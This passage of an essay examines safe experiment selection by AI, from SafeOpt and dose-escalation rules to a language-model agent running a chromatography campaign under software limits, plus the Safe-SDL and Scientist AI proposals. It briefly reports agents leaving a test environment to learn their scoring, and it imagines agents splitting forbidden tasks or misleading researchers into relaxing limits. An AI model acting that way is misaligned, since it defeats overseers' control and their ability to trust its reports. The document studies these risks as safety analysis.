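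In a later clinical experiment, reported in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), the program had more freedom to choose electrodes but also more supervision. A hospital's review board approved the work, and therapists watched every trial. The program started from 132 trials recorded with standard settings. It could then propose only electrode arrangements that agreed with clinical experience, and each stimulation lasted 800 milliseconds.

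Part of the safety measurement in this experiment was a score that the patient and the therapists gave after a stimulation. A patient can report a strange sensation that the designers hadn't thought to list, so such a score covers some omitted effects, but it can't cover harm that the patient doesn't feel.

A small menu also makes it possible to check a program's answer independently by testing options across the menu, which nobody could do for an agent with trillions of possible procedures. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, a program adjusted one setting, the strength of the stimulation, to make six rats respond faster. The strengths it found were similar to those from separate sessions that tested values across the whole range.

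### How much the clean records prove

If every trial carried the same independent risk of a violation, 30 clean flights would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a risk above 9.5 percent per flight, and the 564 clean stimulations would rule out a risk above 0.53 percent per stimulation. Neither independence nor equal risk quite holds, because each choice depends on earlier results and the program may take greater risks as its safe set grows.

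The guarantee of safe Bayesian optimization also applies to whole runs, and 564 trials with one patient count as one run. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, even the rule of thumb of setting β to 2 usually produced a run without safety violations on the function where it performed worst. So the hardware tests show that the method can work on real equipment, but they are too few to give a reliable failure rate. The researchers also measured no effects outside the experiment except those they had already decided to monitor.

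### Tests in simulation

Simulations can supply many more runs, and they let researchers look up the true best setting. Lee and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering*, compared four methods on a standard model of a chemical reactor. Even a reactor that is narrow in the designer's sense can be awkward for the available software. Lee and del Rio Chanona point out that SafeOpt and a related method, GoOSE, struggle with settings that vary continuously, because both need a finite list of settings. As originally designed, those two and a third method, StableOpt, also can't handle several constraints at once.

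Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, applied the approach to mobile networks, which they believe nobody had done before. A program adjusted an antenna's tilt in some tests and its beam width in others, while keeping enough users above a minimum signal strength. The simulations covered 15 networks, with 10 starting points for each and up to 60 steps per run. Their method, which starts with data from a similar antenna elsewhere, found the best tilt about seven steps sooner than an earlier version of SafeOpt. That could save a week in a live network where each measurement takes a day.

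Castell Blasco and Bouton scaled each network's results using their true minimum and maximum, which the simulator supplied. The operator of a live network would have to estimate these values from records or from other antennas. The constraint counts the users who have an adequate signal, so one street could lose its coverage as long as the total stayed high enough.

Simulations of brain stimulation give the opposing side some support. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* covers many possible patterns of response and types of safety limit. It reports that standard methods tested the edges of the parameter range too often and performed poorly when the stimulation had only a small effect, as is usual in neurology and psychiatry. Slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure. Methods that corrected the oversampling of the edges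 did substantially better, so the tendency is real in this narrow domain, but a designer can reduce it.

### Dose escalation in human trials

Doctors chose experiments under safety constraints long before software did. The first trial of a new cancer drug usually starts at a low dose and increases it in steps, to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. In the traditional "3 + 3" design, three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three receive a higher dose. If one patient has a severe reaction, three more receive the same dose, and the dose increases only if none of those three reacts severely. If two or more patients at a dose react severely, the increases stop.

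This rule needs no statistical model, and its risks are easy to calculate. A dose that causes severe reactions in half of all patients has a 17 percent chance of passing, while one that causes them in a tenth of patients has a 91 percent chance.

In 1998 the statisticians James Babb, André Rogatko and Shelemyahu Zacks proposed a Bayesian alternative called escalation with overdose control. Let m be the maximum tolerated dose, defined as the dose at which a chosen share of patients, often a third, would have a severe reaction. The next patient receives the highest dose x that satisfies

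P(m < x | results so far) ≤ α

so the chance that the dose is too high never exceeds α, according to the model. A common choice for α is 25 percent.

Suppose a trial has doses of 10, 20, 40 and 60 milligrams, and the chances that m equals each of them are currently 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. The chance that 20 milligrams is too much is 10 percent, and for 40 milligrams it is 30 percent, so the next patient receives 20. Suppose also that the chance of a severe reaction is 30 percent at m, 60 percent one step above it, 10 percent one step below and 5 percent two steps below. If the patient has no severe reaction, the chance that 40 milligrams is too much falls to 22 percent, and the next patient receives 40. If the patient does have one, the chance that 20 milligrams is too much rises to 35 percent, and the next patient receives 10.

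The rule is designed to always pick the highest dose it allows. These trials also accept a much greater chance of a violation than SafeOpt is supposed to. People accept this partly because a dose that is too low may do nothing for a patient with advanced cancer, and partly because doctors can often treat a severe reaction or stop the drug.

Much of the protection comes from outside the dosing rule. Before the first patient receives the drug, a regulator and an ethics committee examine the protocol, including the doses, the criteria for taking part and the conditions for stopping. In many trials, a committee also reviews the safety data before each dose increase. Doctors can refuse to give a recommended dose, and patients can withdraw. The dosing rule can't add doses to the protocol or change who checks it.

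The constraint also covers more than a list of named effects. Trials usually define a dose-limiting reaction largely by its severity, so an unexpected liver failure can count even if nobody mentioned the liver beforehand. Investigators must also record other unexpected reactions and report serious ones that the drug may have caused. This weakens the premise that a constraint limits only what is written into it, at least for harm that appears in the patient during the observation period. Reviewers can still approve a limit based on the wrong model, as they did for TGN1412.

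Institutions also check the results of a trial before they can have wide influence. A successful first trial normally leads to larger trials, and a regulator must approve the drug before companies can market it. The dosing formula is the easiest part of this system for a self-driving laboratory to copy. If a laboratory copied the formula without the institutions, its owner could not infer much about its safety from the record of human trials.

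### The best setting that a cautious search can reach

Caution has a price even when it works. Since SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe gap, it aims only for the best setting it can safely reach, which Berkenkamp and colleagues define precisely for several constraints. With the Lipschitz constant L and the distance d as before, let ε be the accuracy to which the program can learn the constraint functions gᵢ. From a safe set S, one round of exploration can reach

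R(S) = S together with every x′ such that, for each i, some x in S has gᵢ(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0

The safely reachable set is the set of settings found by repeating this step from the starting settings until it adds nothing new. The best setting in that set, the safely reachable optimum, may be much worse than the best safe setting on the menu.

The program can miss the best setting even when no unsafe settings lie in the way. Suppose an oven has settings from 0 to 10 in whole steps, with one constraint, L = 2 and ε = 0.5. The program starts at 3, where the safety margin is 3. It can certify settings up to (3 − 0.5)/2 = 1.25 away, which adds 2 and 4. If the margin at 4 is 2.4, the distance from there is only 0.95, so the program can't certify 5. It will never go above 4, even if every setting from 5 to 10 is safe and the best one is 9. If the designer knew that the slope never exceeded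 1.5, the distance from 4 would be 1.27 and the search could continue.

Simplifying the search can further limit which settings it reaches. The method that Kirschner and others used on the X-ray laser searches along one straight line at a time, which makes it practical for tuning dozens of parameters. But *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* notes that it can fail when the safe settings form a U shape, because a line between the two arms passes through unsafe settings. SafeOpt could reach the other arm by following the safe settings around the bend.

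One remedy is to start with more knowledge. Castell Blasco and Bouton note that a search with a badly placed starting point and very cautious settings may never leave its initial region. In one of their examples, the program used data from a similar antenna to find three separate safe regions to explore. It gives this data less weight than its own measurements, but whether jumping to another region is justified still depends on how similar the antennas are. If they are less similar than assumed, the program could classify an unsafe setting as safe.

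Caution doesn't always make experiments slower or their results worse. On the proton accelerator, Kirschner and colleagues limited each step to a tenth of the allowed range. Comparable runs without this limit took about one and a half times as long, because the machine took longer to settle after each large change. The limit didn't noticeably worsen the final result.

### When conditions drift

Stable conditions are the hardest of the five to guarantee, since seals wear out and patients' bodies change. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, developed a version of SafeOpt for this problem. It requires a limit on how much each function can change from one time step to the next, written L(t). A new setting x′ joins the safe set only if some setting x in the previous safe set satisfies

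ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ 0

for every constraint, where ℓ(x) is the lower bound on the constrained quantity. Old measurements also lose value. If a reactor's safety margin can shrink by 0.1 per run, a lower bound of 2 at some setting will no longer certify it after about 20 runs unless new readings support it.

Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated safe region, a circle of radius 1 that moves back and forth every 50 steps. The starting setting is initially 0.3 from the centre, but by step 30 the centre has moved and the same setting is 1.09 away, which makes it unsafe. Ordinary SafeOpt still classed it as safe, because it never reclassifies a setting that it has certified as safe. At the three times they show, the new method's safe set stayed inside the true region, while SafeOpt's included unsafe settings.

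In a model of a gas-compressor station, the new method's safe sets also contained far fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they covered less of the region that was really safe. If conditions can change quickly, the new method's safe set may become empty, and then the program stops. Stopping is sensible when the equipment can be left idle, but it is less useful when the process has to keep running and someone must choose a setting.

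A designer may be able to base L(t) on how fast a seal wears under normal use, but a seal that suddenly splits breaks the assumption. Drift can also change the route to the outside. If a filter on the exhaust slowly clogs or tears, φ changes while the pressure readings stay the same, so a method that tracks only the constrained quantity can't detect the problem.

### A theorem about agents that try everything

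The most general formal result on the opposing side comes from Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider an agent that acts, observes what happens and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The world could follow any rules that a computer can calculate. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world ν,

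V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

as its history h grows. V^π(h) is the discounted average reward the agent can expect from then on, and V*(h) is the most that any policy could expect from the same position. The standard is fairly modest because it ignores past losses. An agent that falls into a trap meets it by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

Cohen and colleagues prove that even this is dangerous, provided the true world never offers nearly maximal reward forever. With probability 1, every event then either happens or becomes inaccessible, which roughly means the agent permanently loses any recognizable chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

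The proof relies on possibilities the agent can't rule out. Suppose it stops pressing a certain button after the 50th press. In some possible world, everything so far has been identical, but the 51st press would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would fall short in that world for good, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore press again, and the same reasoning applies after the 51st press. If every press has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n presses is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 percent for 100 presses and 0.004 percent for 1,000.

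The theorem applies to any event that would show up in the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards, including the poisoning of a river that the agent can observe. Cohen and colleagues discuss three asymptotically optimal agents, two of which explore according to expected information gain. The result therefore supports the worry about information-seeking agents with broad powers, although it doesn't show how long the harm would take to occur.

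The theorem does not carry over to SafeOpt with a fixed, known menu, because it is about agents that must do well in every computable world, and SafeOpt rules out nearly all of those worlds from the start. SafeOpt assumes that a setting has the same average result every time, which excludes a button that behaves differently on the 51st press. Once SafeOpt has ruled out a setting as the best, it doesn't need to keep testing that setting to find the best one. It also guarantees finding only the best setting it can reach safely, so it can leave a dangerous setting untested forever.

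Even a program that kept trying every setting on its menu could cause only the events those settings allow. If no combination of valve positions can send poison to the river, that event is inaccessible from the start, and the theorem holds without anyone being harmed.

These exemptions depend on the laboratory matching the designer's description. SafeOpt, for example, assumes away events such as a seal failing on the 51st run. An agent that can order equipment or invent procedures has no fixed menu of experiments, so its designer can rule out much less. For agents in unfamiliar and dangerous environments, Cohen and colleagues propose leaving the exploration to a trusted mentor, as in BoMAI. They prove that such an agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, who needn't be especially skilled. But the safety of the exploration depends on the mentor being careful.

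## Language-model agents that choose laboratory experiments

The programs that tuned drones, accelerators and electrodes had one kind of output, the next setting to try, but a language-model agent has many. Its language model (software that generates text) decides what to do next and does it by calling tools, such as a search engine or an instrument's control software. King distinguishes self-driving laboratories, which work within a defined domain, from agentic systems, which plan research in many steps but may never act on the physical world. Some systems are both, such as Coscientist, one of King's examples, which combined language models with internet search, code execution and automated chemistry equipment.

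A laboratory can give a language-model agent the same short list of experiments that it would give a tuner, a program that only outputs settings. The case for narrow domains then applies to the agent's experiments, but its other actions need a separate argument.

### What an agent can do besides experiments

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, note that Bayesian optimization works well when each experiment is a single expensive query. Language-model agents can also write plans, look up past results and coordinate several instruments.

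Let x be the experiment and m everything else the agent does in the same round, such as the searches it makes, the code it runs and the messages it sends. The effect on an outside quantity is then w(x, m) instead of w(x). A constraint g(x) ≤ c limits x but not m, and the worst possible effect is

W = max over x in M and m in A of |w(x, m)|

where M is the menu of experiments and A is the set of other actions available to the agent. For a tuner, A contains only "do nothing". For an agent, it is enormous. A message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 could take 10⁶⁰ forms. Most of them are nonsense, but nobody can inspect them all, as someone could inspect a menu of 28 experiments.

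Suppose only the owner can open the invented reactor's bypass valve. A tuner that controls a and b can't vent anything through it. An agent with the same two controls could write to the owner, perhaps through an honest mistake, that the valve needs flushing before the next run. If she believes the agent and opens the valve fully, 500 units go outdoors while the pressure stays within its limit.

A laboratory can restrict these other actions too. It can run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to other systems, and log every message. Even a web search sends the query to someone else's computer, so a laboratory with secrets may want to restrict searches as well. But the theorems about safe sets don't apply to these limits on computing and communication, so the designer has to justify them separately.

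Chen and colleagues recommend treating the language model as a controller that proposes experimental actions, while conventional software checks and executes them. They warn that without such checks, the model's suggestions can be hard to reproduce and can violate safety constraints in subtle ways.

### A chromatography campaign within approved limits

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that patched the simulated rulebooks, tested an arrangement of this kind on a real instrument in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. They used a liquid chromatograph with a mass spectrometer, which separates the components of a mixture and measures the mass of their molecules. Each injection measures one sample.

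The aim was to find which oxidant best turns the compound p-toluidine into an azo dye. The agent proposed a screen of six oxidant systems at four concentrations, and chemists reviewed it. People then pipetted the 24 reactions and four controls by hand into separate wells of a plastic plate. The agent then had to choose which wells to measure, and in what order, and interpret the results.

Before the campaign, the agent drafted its own limits from the researcher's requirements. The limits covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the permitted wells, the injection volume and the number of injections. The researcher approved them once and separately switched on "agent execution". The agent could then submit measurements without asking for approval each time. Software on the laboratory's server and on the instrument's computer checked every submission, and the agent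 had no direct control of the instrument.

The agent's longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It found that potassium permanganate produced far more dye than any other oxidant. The best wells of the next three systems reached only about 7 to 8 percent of the top result, and those three were too close together to rank reliably. A separate analysis of the same data in the manufacturer's software agreed. Three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye and found it consistent with the evidence, and a sample of the pure compound later confirmed it. Two wells yielded no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failed transfers.

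The physical side of this campaign fits the narrow-domain argument well. The approved method runs at 0.6 millilitres a minute for seven minutes, so each injection uses about 4.2 millilitres of solvent. A budget of 30 injections therefore caps the campaign's solvent use at about 126 millilitres, although there is no explicit limit on solvent. This is a real example of a function φ that links a constrained quantity (injections) to an outside effect (solvent use). The cap holds however the agent chooses the wells, but it depends on the method staying fixed, since a longer run or a faster flow would use more solvent.

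### What the software refused

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet enabled agent execution | 1 |
| A campaign already existed for this experiment | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
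| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Three of these refusals protected the researcher's authority. One blocked an injection before she had given permission, and two prevented the agent from creating a second set of limits for the same experiment. An injection budget would barely limit an agent that could start a new campaign whenever it liked. The other nine refusals prevented duplicates, loops and clashes over the instrument.

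Liu and colleagues report that no submission used an unapproved method and that the agent did not exceed the injection budget. But none of the 12 refusals was for an unapproved method, a forbidden well or an injection over the budget. The agent apparently never made such a request in the physical campaign, so the campaign did not test whether the software would have blocked one.

There were only 32 injections in all, so most of the 465 calls can't have been requests for a measurement, and 12 out of 465 shouldn't be read as a failure rate. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. The software refused one more request after Liu and colleagues had exported the record, because someone was operating the instrument directly at the time.

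The agent responded to the refusals as its designers intended. Its instructions told it to treat a refusal as information to learn from. When the software blocked its early injection, it posted the request in the shared project room for the researcher to review. That is good behaviour, but it also shows that the agent could reach the instrument another way, by writing to the person who could lift the block.

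Liu and colleagues did not test an agent that was looking for ways around its limits. Such an agent might split a forbidden task into permitted steps, or give the researcher a misleading reason to approve more. Other agents have been less cooperative. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI agents had left their test environment, apparently to learn how it scored them.

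### Limits that people can change

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. The checks then enforced the new limit as if it had been the original.

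The change did no harm, because the campaign used exactly 20 injections and would have met the original limit as well. Liu and colleagues report that the researcher, not the agent, wanted the change. But they acknowledge, as a limitation of the design, that the approval step does not fully control the limits. Anyone relying on the budget to bound an outside effect would also have to control who can write to that record.

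The budget also didn't count a solvent blank or the 11 single injections the agent had submitted before the researcher approved the campaign, so the total of 32 exceeded even the raised limit. The execution switch lets the agent submit single injections directly, so a designer who wants to cap the solvent from the instrument needs a limit on the instrument as well as the campaign.

A domain stays narrow only if the selector can't change its own list of permitted experiments. In this campaign the agent couldn't approve anything, but it proposed the reactions and drafted the limits that people approved. Chemists can properly check such a proposal when it covers 28 wells of familiar chemicals, but approval could become a formality with thousands of candidates or at the end of a long day. The agent can also argue for a longer list. A tuner's calculations may show that relaxing a limit would yield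 more information, but someone has to look for that result. An agent can report it to its supervisor and give reasons for relaxing the limit.

The researcher could also have used an emergency stop, but nobody triggered it during the campaign. It should refuse new submissions and stop the software from waking the agent when results arrive, while letting an injection already under way finish. That is sensible for a seven-minute measurement but would be a poor rule for a reaction that is overheating.

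Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical", meaning that the software checks whether a request has permission, not whether the experiment is hazardous. A request could have passed every check even if an approved well had contained something explosive. The chemical safety of the campaign came mainly from the people who reviewed the reactions and mixed them in volumes of 0.2 millilitres. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate agent to assess hazards before anyone approves the limits. They also want to extend the system to preparing samples, which would mean that the agent's choices led to new reactions.

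### How the budget shaped the search

The researcher had asked for every well, so the physical campaign couldn't show how good the agent's choices are when injections are scarce. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns on the recorded data, with budgets from 1 to 28 injections. The language model was Claude Opus 5. The simulator released a well's data only when the agent selected that well.

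The agent never identified the best well with one or two injections. It did so in two of three campaigns with four injections, and in all 14 campaigns with eight or more. It typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. Random order is a weak baseline, as Liu and colleagues say, because a fixed schedule or Bayesian optimization could also have exploited the layout of the plate.

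The budget also affected how the agent searched. When the budget covered all 28 wells, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at its 21st injection. With a smaller budget, it started with the wells it expected to be informative. This observation rests on a single full-budget campaign, but it suggests that limiting the number of experiments can change which ones an agent runs. A designer who tightens a budget to reduce outside effects may therefore get fewer but individually more extreme experiments.

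With a tuner, she could check this in advance by calculating the score of each setting. She can't do that here, because the language model picks the next well from the objective, the results so far and the remaining budget, and the campaign tools contain no coded rule for the choice. She can run simulated campaigns, as Liu and colleagues did, but from them she learns only about situations similar to the ones she simulates.

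### Designs for safer self-driving laboratories

Other researchers have proposed checks on the physical hazards that the chromatography software did not account for. *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) starts from the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", its term for the problem that a language model can write a valid command that would be dangerous to carry out. The proposed framework puts several barriers between the model and the equipment.

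One barrier is an operational design domain, a list of limits on how the laboratory may run, such as maximum temperatures and forbidden combinations of chemicals. Another is a transaction protocol. For each operation, the software records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and tests the simulated path against the limits. It carries out the operation only if the test passes, and then confirms the result.

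The third barrier works while the equipment is running. A control barrier function h measures the margin to a limit, and the controller restricts how fast that margin may shrink. In the simplest version, the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. For the reactor's pressure limit of 10, h is 10 minus the pressure. Suppose the AI can set the rate at which pressure rises and γ is 0.5 per minute. At a pressure of 8, the margin is 2, so the pressure may rise by at most 1 unit a minute. If the AI asks for 3, the controller gives it 1. At 9.5, the most it allows is 0.25. The pressure can approach 10 but never pass it, provided that the model of the reactor is right, the sensors work and the controls respond in time.

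This protects against a bad plan that SafeOpt would not catch, because SafeOpt chooses a setting but doesn't monitor what happens during the minutes it takes to reach it. Like SafeOpt, it doesn't protect against omitted effects such as venting through the bypass valve.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the framework with an example in which an AI planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes. They describe this as a documented intervention but present it as a timeline diagram, and they leave empirical results from deployment to future versions. Most of their other evidence comes from systems and benchmarks that other groups built. The benchmarks indicate that language models often miss laboratory hazards, which is a good reason to want barriers like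 the framework's but doesn't show that they work.

In one reported synthesis, an automated system made its intended product together with a by-product of exactly the same mass, and the mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish the two. The software treated the step as a success and continued, ending with a complicated mixture. This harmed only the science, but a safety check that relied on the same reading would also have been wrong.

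Some measures in *Safe-SDL* do not depend on predicting what the AI will do. For example, a pressure vessel can have a disk that ruptures before the vessel does, and a laboratory can limit the total energy available for release. These measures directly reduce the worst effect that any available experiment can have, regardless of who or what chooses it. Of the paper's measures, they also have the longest history outside AI.

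In *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), Leong, Griesbach and colleagues argue that safety has to move to the forefront of research as these laboratories take on more kinds of chemical process. The chromatography campaign shows that practice is still far from this. Its tested checks dealt with permission and queues, while the combined system of barriers against heat and toxic release in *Safe-SDL* is still a proposal. Zhang and colleagues also list as an open problem that, if a system could form its own hypotheses, reviewing each experiment would no longer be enough and whole research programmes would need safety reviews.

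### Separating experiment design from the pursuit of goals

Another approach is to keep the broad knowledge of a language-model agent but remove its agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions without trying to change anything. They argue that to become dangerous in the way they fear, an AI needs goals, intelligence and a range of possible actions. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities as answers. They add that agents with narrow abilities, such as one that operates a drug-discovery robot, might be safe enough to run if their actions stay within their specialty.

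The design has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights them by how well they fit and how simple they are. An inference machine averages the predictions of those theories. To design experiments, a generator would propose informative candidates, and the system would estimate how much information each is expected to provide about the theories. People would then carry out or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data.

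The generator would draw experiments at random, favouring those with a higher information gain, whereas an ordinary selection rule always proposes the experiment with the highest score. In the reactor, suppose information grows as a + 2b and the chance of each allowed setting is proportional to its information. The average emission is then 23.3 units, compared with 100 for a rule that always takes the maximum and 16.7 for purely random choice. The average information falls from 20 units to 11.7. Random draws therefore greatly weaken the push towards the limit, but they also considerably reduce learning. They don't bound the emission, since about 7 runs in 100 would still emit more than 64 units.

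Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI as a guardrail against dangerous experiments. It would estimate the probability that a proposed experiment causes harm and reject the proposal if that probability is above a threshold. This is the most direct answer to the premise that a constraint limits only what is written into it, because the designer wouldn't have to list harms such as emissions, residues and dead fish. But the system would have to understand what people count as harm, and at least one theory that it gives enough weight would have to predict that harm.

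The preference for simple theories can work against the second requirement. In the scheme that Bengio and colleagues describe, each additional bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. They argue that theories with hidden agendas will therefore get little weight, since 10 extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable. The same penalty applies to theories that predict an unusual hazard. Suppose one theory holds that a drug affects humans the same way it affects monkeys. Another fits the data equally well but needs 10 more bits to describe a difference between human and monkey immune cells. If only the second theory predicts harm, and predicts it with certainty, the estimated probability of harm is about 0.1 percent. A guardrail that blocks trials when this probability exceeds 1 percent would let the trial go ahead. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 percent would stop it,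 but would also stop many harmless trials.

Bengio and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Answers influence the people who read them, so a system that only predicts can still change the world. A forecast can make itself come true. If the system optimized for long-run accuracy, it would have an incentive to make the world more predictable. They would therefore train it on a fixed objective that does not depend on what happens in the world, and ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That works for a forecast, but an experiment proposal is useless unless somebody sees it. A second copy of the system could assess the effects of revealing a proposal, but it would face the same difficulty of predicting what people will do with the proposal.

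Users could also turn Scientist AI back into an agent by building a program that repeatedly queries it for what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carries out the answer. Bengio and colleagues intend each query to start with no memory of earlier ones, and they warn that feeding outputs and new observations back in would create the kind of system they want to avoid. A fully automated laboratory comes close to this, because it runs each proposed experiment, returns the result and requests the next proposal. In their version, each proposal goes through people before the experiment is run, but people are the slowest part of the cycle, so anyone who needs results quickly will want to automate their role.

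Even a search for information can go wrong, for instance if the system proposes tampering with the source of its data. Bengio and colleagues suggest excluding such tampering from the scope of the experiments and treating the AI's own computations as outside the world it is asked about. That exclusion is itself a constraint that someone has to specify. Their proposal is also largely untested. When they made it, researchers had tried the inference methods only on domain-specific theories with descriptions short enough for fairly small neural networks, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains to be shown how the methods can scale.

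The Scientist AI proposal predicts that a narrow version that knows only the relevant field would be enough for much of science. That would suit the part of the system that proposes experiments, but it suits the guardrail less well, because a model that knows only chemistry can't estimate a new catalyst's effects on a river or an industry.
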